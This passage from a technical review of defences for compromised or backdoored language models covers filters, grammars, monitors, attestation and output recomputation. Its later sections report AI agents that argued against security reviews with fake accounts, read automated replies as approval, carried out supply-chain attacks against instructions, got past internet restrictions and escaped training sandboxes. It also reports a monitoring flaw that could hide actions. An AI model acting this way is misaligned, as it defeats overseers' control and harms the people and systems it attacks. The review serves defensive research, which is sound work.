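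But the result on output filters depends on a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can measure, and that appears only when something downstream does far more computation than either of them. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the difficult kind is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. By contrast, a person has to be able to read and follow a recipe for a nerve agent, so a filter with the same knowledge could in principle recognise it.

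### Possible models and common ones

Both theorems show that bad cases exist but don't estimate how many models behave this way. They would remain true even if a filter caught every harmful output from every model in use today. Ball and colleagues argue that the theorems are still relevant because an outside body such as a regulator needs a filter that works on any model, so one counterexample is enough to defeat it. They also note that weaknesses that once looked contrived have caused real losses. In 2016, an attacker used one to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

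How much an operator should worry depends on who changed the weights. Abliteration removes refusals but doesn't give a model a hidden procedure for solving puzzles. An attacker who trains the weights can try to add one, so its rarity among ordinary models doesn't protect the operator. However, the model would have to do long, exact calculations with enormous numbers, which language models do poorly without tools.

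Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past safeguards, and on the answers from three models fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts and then 59–67% of the answers to them, so 20–23% of attempts got past both checks. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the prompts and 83–90% of the answers, so 66–71% of attempts got past both. Disguising the prompts raised the share that got past the input check to as much as 88% for Llama Guard 2 and 92% for ShieldGemma.

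These figures count every answer that the filter passed, including any harmless ones, so they overstate the harm. They are still worrying for an operator who puts a small, general-purpose filter behind an abliterated model. But they don't show that filtering must fail. Attacks on Anthropic's most recent classifiers succeeded far less often, though under a stricter definition of success and against a model that also refused requests. The theorems don't explain the difference between such systems, which depends on how well developers build and train them.

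### Training the model itself

If outside checks fall short, the obvious alternative is to make the model itself safe. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence for this approach among the studies discussed here. The researchers train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data, scoring each token of its response separately.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The student reads a document containing an injected instruction and writes a response. The teacher, which stays unchanged, reads the same document without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. The training signal for token z_t is

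A_t = log p_teacher(z_t) − log p_student(z_t).

Suppose the student assigns a probability of 0.5 to a token that obeys the injection, while the teacher assigns it 0.001. The signal is ln(0.001/0.5) ≈ −6.2, so training makes the token much less likely. If the student assigns 0.4 to a token that answers the user's question and the teacher assigns it 0.5, the signal is ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ +0.2, so training makes that token slightly more likely. Earlier methods gave the whole response a single score, even if it both answered the user's question and obeyed the injection.

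Peng and colleagues compared their method with Meta-SecAlign and GRPO on Qwen3.6-27B. The adaptive attack trains a separate attacker model against each defended model and gets ten tries per example.

| Training | Fixed attacks successful | Adaptive attacks successful | AgentDojo attacks successful | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
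| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

The fall from 94.0% to 9.0% is impressive, especially because the average score on seven tests of general ability stayed at 88.1%. On AgentDojo, the model trained with GRPO stopped more attacks but completed fewer tasks, and the test used a fixed set of attacks. Peng and colleagues say their results challenge the view that "you cannot rely on the model to be secure".

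The researchers expect that stronger attacks may break the model, and they recommend limits on actions, monitoring and minimal tool access in addition to training. The method assumes that the system clearly marks which input is trusted, and it doesn't address malicious users. It could also make some monitoring harder, because the trained model reasons as if the injection weren't there, and a detector that reads its reasoning may find no sign of an attack.

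The main objection is that this protection is stored in the weights. SecOPD stores it in an adapter, a small set of added parameters. An attacker who can alter the weights can remove the adapter or train the model to behave differently. Training that resists abliteration has the same weakness. Abliteration might leave some resistance to injection intact, but nobody seems to have tested this.

An operator who downloads a suspect model could apply SecOPD to it, but this probably wouldn't remove a backdoor. The teacher is a copy of the suspect model, so it would reinforce the backdoored behaviour whenever the trigger appeared in its input. If the trigger never appears in the training examples, nothing in the training would target that behaviour.

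Training and outside checks are therefore most useful together. By the r × p bound described earlier, a model that proposes a forbidden action 9% of the time, behind a check that misses at most 10% of such actions, carries one out at most 0.9% of the time. If an attacker replaces the weights, the protection from training is lost and the model may propose forbidden actions every time, but the check still limits the rate at which it carries them out to 10%.

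### Free text, narrow choices and actions

The sceptics' arguments are strongest against free text. The table shows how far each one reaches.

| Argument | Free text | Narrow choices | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid output can be wrong | Defeats grammars and permission rules; a filter catches only errors it can recognise from the text | Defeats the grammar if any permitted answer could do serious harm | Forbidden actions stay blocked, but a permitted one can be a mistake |
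| A permitted output can hide information | Defeats grammars and weak detectors; constant rewriting removes much of what the wording carries | Allows up to log₂ M bits per response, which the operator can ration | Depends on who can observe the action and on how freely the model can choose its details |
| Filtering can be intractable | Rules out a general guarantee from learned filters | Does not apply if the operator can inspect every permitted output | Does not apply to fixed rules, though it does to free text inside an action |

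The intractability results don't affect a reference monitor that forbids all email to strangers, because the monitor never has to decide whether an email is harmful. They don't defeat consensus sampling either, because it doesn't look for harm. Its limit of log₂(R + 1) extra bits per response also leaves a hostile model almost no room to hide a puzzle. But consensus sampling often abstains on long text, where a filter would be most useful.

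Hidden information does damage only if it reaches someone who can use it. In the vendor example, suppose a grammar fixes the user's own address as the only recipient. The summary could then contain thousands of hidden bits without harm, as long as the attacker can't read the user's mail and the user doesn't forward the summary. Controlling the destination is easier than inspecting the text, and it works even if nobody knows how the model might hide the data.

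Output-side controls don't ensure that a summary is accurate. If a backdoored model summarises a document and leaves out a clause that would cost the user money, the summary can still fit the required grammar and contain nothing the monitor would flag, and a filter for harmful content will probably pass it too. The user can read the original document, ask an independent model to summarise it as well, or decide not to use weights of doubtful origin for this task.

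## Whether the check stays out of the attacker's reach

Every argument for an output-side control assumes that the attacker has taken over the model but cannot tamper with the control. The proofs and measured rates no longer apply if the attacker can also rewrite the grammar, retrain the filter or switch off the monitor. An operator should therefore choose a control based on which components must stay uncompromised for it to work, and whether the operator can protect them from the attacker.

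| Control | Trusted base | What can be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | The grammar, the code that turns it into masks, and the engine that applies them and samples | The model's weights and everything it reads |
| Reference monitor | The policy, the monitor's code, and its record of what the agent has read | The same and, if the monitor runs on another machine, the engine |
| Learned filter | The filter's weights, its threshold, and the software that stops a flagged reply | The guarded model, if the filter doesn't share its weaknesses |
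| Comparison with trusted models | Enough sound models, and a sampler that computes the probabilities it really samples from | The remaining models |

An operator can read a grammar or a policy line by line but can't read a filter's weights that way, so has to rely on their origin and on test results. All four controls also need every relevant output to pass through them, since even a flawless monitor can't stop an action that bypasses it.

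### Who writes the grammar

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) shows that a grammar supplied by an attacker can weaken an uncompromised model's refusals. The operator must therefore write or at least approve the grammar, and never take it from a user or a document the model reads.

This rule is easy to break by accident. Some companies that sell access to a model let customers submit grammars as an ordinary feature. An agent that uses a remote tool may also build its grammar from the tool's description of its own arguments, which lets whoever runs the tool write part of the grammar. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking remote tools, guards against the same problem in permissions by not letting a remote tool's description widen what the user's side has authorised.

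A company that accepts customers' grammars can put a learned filter behind the model or train the model to stay safe under any grammar. Zhang and colleagues chose training, partly because a developer can't control the filters on a model that other people run. Their method, CodeShield, trains the model to write harmless code unrelated to the request when the format leaves no room for a written refusal.

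The researchers collected 2,000 malicious requests. For each one they gathered a refusal, a harmful program and five harmless programs on other subjects. The model then learned to prefer the refusal to each harmless program, and each harmless program to the harmful one, which makes 20,000 comparisons. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training minimises

−log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where s(y) = β · log(P_new(y) / P_old(y)).

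P_old is the response's probability before training, P_new its current probability, β a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both values of s start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69. If training raises the difference between them to 3, the loss falls to about 0.05.

The table gives the share of 502 malicious requests for which the model produced harmful output under an attacker's grammar, averaged over two benchmarks. In the last column, another model could revise the grammar up to ten times.

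| Model | No extra training | Ordinary refusal training | CodeShield | CodeShield, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of the adaptive attack as small, but it nearly doubled the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining rates are also uncertain because a language model graded the outputs, and it agreed with human graders on only 87 of 100 outputs. The share of ordinary coding problems solved at the first attempt fell from 53.7% to 46.9% for LLaMA3-8B but rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B.

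CodeShield protects sound models from hostile grammars but, like other safety training, not from an attacker who can edit the weights.

### When the filter fails with the model

Suppose that a model gives in to 10 of 100 attacks, and that a filter misses 10 of the same 100. If the failures are independent, about one attack gets past both. If the filter misses exactly the ten that the model gives in to, all ten get through and the filter has added nothing. In general, with failure rates a and m and a correlation ρ between the failures,

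P(both fail) = am + ρ · √(a(1 − a) · m(1 − m)).

With a = m = 0.1, this gives 1% for ρ = 0, 5.5% for ρ = 0.5 and 10% for ρ = 1. An operator who multiplies two separately measured rates assumes that ρ = 0.

A filter built from the same downloaded weights as the model may inherit its backdoor, which is one reason to expect a higher value. Even models without a backdoor can be poor judges of models from their own family, as SmolLM2 and GLM-4 were in the refusal test by Agnihotri and colleagues. That test was small and measured a judge's errors rather than a deployed filter's, but it shows how a model and a check from the same family can be wrong together.

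An attacker may also reach a filter through the text it reads. A language model that screens the vendor's document for injections has to read them, and they may work on it too. An operator can show the filter only the output, but a compromised model can include instructions to the filter in that output. A reference monitor is much less exposed. For example, when it compares an email's recipient with the one permitted address, nothing in the body of the email can change the result.

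A capable model may try to influence a check without an attacker telling it to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes simulations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In some of them, the OpenAI model used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It also often asked permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An approval step therefore needs an approver who reads the request and can refuse it.

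An operator can measure how much the model's and the filter's failures overlap by running the same attacks against the model alone, the filter alone and the two together. The test should include text from a compromised model, because the failures may be less correlated when the model is healthy.

### The same weights with filters on and off

A filter that runs as separate software can be switched on or off without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it without the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block help with hacking.

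AISI published the results of those simulations on 28 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others depend on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

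The results show what can happen without the filters, which an operator needs to know to judge how much depends on them. They don't show how many of these attacks the filters would have stopped. Help Net Security reports AISI's remark that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but the remark doesn't establish how often they succeed. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with the filters on, and measuring how often the filters wrongly block harmless work would require a separate test. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

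The same caution applies to later tests. After AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December, OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and the public one had stricter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That reply is relevant to the risk from customers, but it doesn't give a miss rate either.

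AISI has also tested safeguards directly. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. These tests covered whole systems, including the models' own refusals, so they don't isolate the filters' contribution.

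Because the filter is separate from the model, anyone who can change the filter's settings can remove it without touching the model. The settings therefore belong in the trusted base, and the model's tools must not be able to reach them.

### A network restriction with a gap

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a restriction meant to keep it off the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering and used it to question a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

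An alert limits damage only if something acts on it quickly. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. At ten responses a second, a model could send 90,000 responses in that time, far more than the 43 needed to leak an encryption key three bits at a time.

As far as OpenAI's account shows, no attacker was involved, so the model was not compromised in the sense used here. The agent was trying to finish a search task. The incident is still relevant to output-side controls because it shows how a correct rule can fail when the software doesn't enforce it on every route. A model trained by an attacker could look for such gaps deliberately. Training didn't make up for the missing enforcement in this case, even though OpenAI says its reward signal already penalised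 the behaviour correctly.

OpenAI then added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline training environments and a campaign in which its strongest models tried to break out of them.

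Those agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out a route that takes more effort.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers haven't verified the fixes.

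A monitor on the same network as the agent's tools may also be attacked directly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards disabled, had to take administrative control of a simulated company's research systems. Both succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

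The models' task was easier in some ways because nobody was responding to the intrusion, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test doesn't show that either model could defeat a well-defended monitor. But an operator shouldn't assume a monitor is out of reach merely because it runs as a separate program. The monitor should have its own machine and credentials, and accept nothing from the agent except proposed actions.

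### Attesting the software

Even if an operator chooses a sound engine and monitor, someone may replace them later. Attestation is a way to check what software a machine is running. A security chip, or a virtual version of one, records measurements of the software as it loads. When another machine sends a request, the chip signs those measurements together with a fresh random number from the request, so that nobody can reuse an old response. The other machine then compares the measurements with the expected values.

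Ding and colleagues use attestation to protect remote tools. In their example, an agent may update support ticket T-17, but after it receives authorisation, the tool's provider rolls the software back to a vulnerable version. The agent's credentials are still valid, although the software behind the tool has changed. Their system handles such a call as follows:

1. The agent's side fixes the limits of the call, including the tool, the operation and the ticket.
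2. A verifier obtains fresh evidence about the software that will serve the call and signs a result that soon expires.
3. An issuer combines this result with the user's authorisation into a short-lived permit, tied to the sender and to that software.
4. A gate in front of the tool checks the permit immediately before the tool runs.

They tested four harmless scenarios and six attacks, ten times each under five designs. The full design blocked every attack and completed every harmless task. Its 95th-percentile response time for normal calls was 25.7% higher than with ordinary authorisation. They simulated the attestation in the main experiments, although a separate version checked signed measurements from a virtual chip.

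The trusted base includes the verifier, the issuer, the gate and the code that sets the call's limits. Ding and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't cover any path around the gate, and they don't address injected text.

An operator could apply the same principle to the server that runs the model by checking the engine, the masking code and a hash of the weights file. This could reveal a replaced engine that leaves out the mask. But a hash only identifies a file, so if the operator downloaded a backdoored model and recorded its hash as the expected value, the server would still pass attestation.

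### Recomputing the output

The other approach is to check the text the server produced. The replay system from Rinberg and colleagues, described earlier, uses trusted weights to check a random sample of the responses, which a gateway logs along with their seeds.

In the payment decision, if the trusted weights give "deny" a probability of 0.9 and "allow" 0.1, one standard sampling method assigns "deny" the range from 0 to 0.9 and "allow" the range from 0.9 to 1. The seed determines a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.62, the server should have produced "deny". If the log contains "allow" instead, something other than normal sampling from those weights produced it.

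Two correct runs can differ slightly, because computers round their results and may add numbers in a different order. If the boundary moves from 0.900 to 0.901, the chosen token changes only when the seed's number falls between the two. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were close enough to a boundary for this noise to matter. The system therefore estimates how likely the logged token is under normal rounding noise and flags it only if that likelihood is below a threshold.

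Recomputing is faster than generating. The checking server already has the whole response, so it can calculate the probabilities at every position in one pass, typically with three to ten times the throughput of writing the text token by token. The false-positive rate is unclear because the paper gives it as 0.01 in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. A million checks on honest output would produce 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second.

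Checking only a sample works best against leaks spread over many responses. If the server checks a fraction f of responses at random, the probability that it checks at least one of n tampered responses is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1%, it has a 35% chance of checking at least one of the 43 responses that leak a key, but only a 1% chance of checking a single fraudulent payment. To stop the payment, the operator would have to recompute the decision before releasing it. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option.

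The method also requires that the checking server be uncompromised, that any tampering show up in the logs, and that the attacker be unable to predict which responses the server will check. An attacker who has broken into the main server may try the same methods on the checking server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server largely disconnected from the network, or using a copy of the code from before the break-in.

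Above all, recomputing needs reference weights that the operator has reason to trust. If both servers use the same backdoored file, their outputs match even when the trigger appears. The match shows that the server ran the file faithfully but is no evidence that the file is sound. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case, noting that their scheme offers no defence when the model's intended behaviour is the problem.

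| What has gone wrong | Reference weights | What recomputing shows |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes tokens on the server | A sound copy | A mismatch, if the server checks an affected response and the change exceeds rounding noise |
| Someone alters the weights after installation | The original file | A mismatch wherever the alteration changes a checked token beyond rounding noise |
| The weights were altered before download | The same altered file | A match |

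In the last case, the operator needs evidence from outside the file, such as a hash published by the original developer through a channel the attacker doesn't control. A matching hash rules out later tampering, but not a backdoor that the developer, or someone who poisoned the training data, had already introduced.
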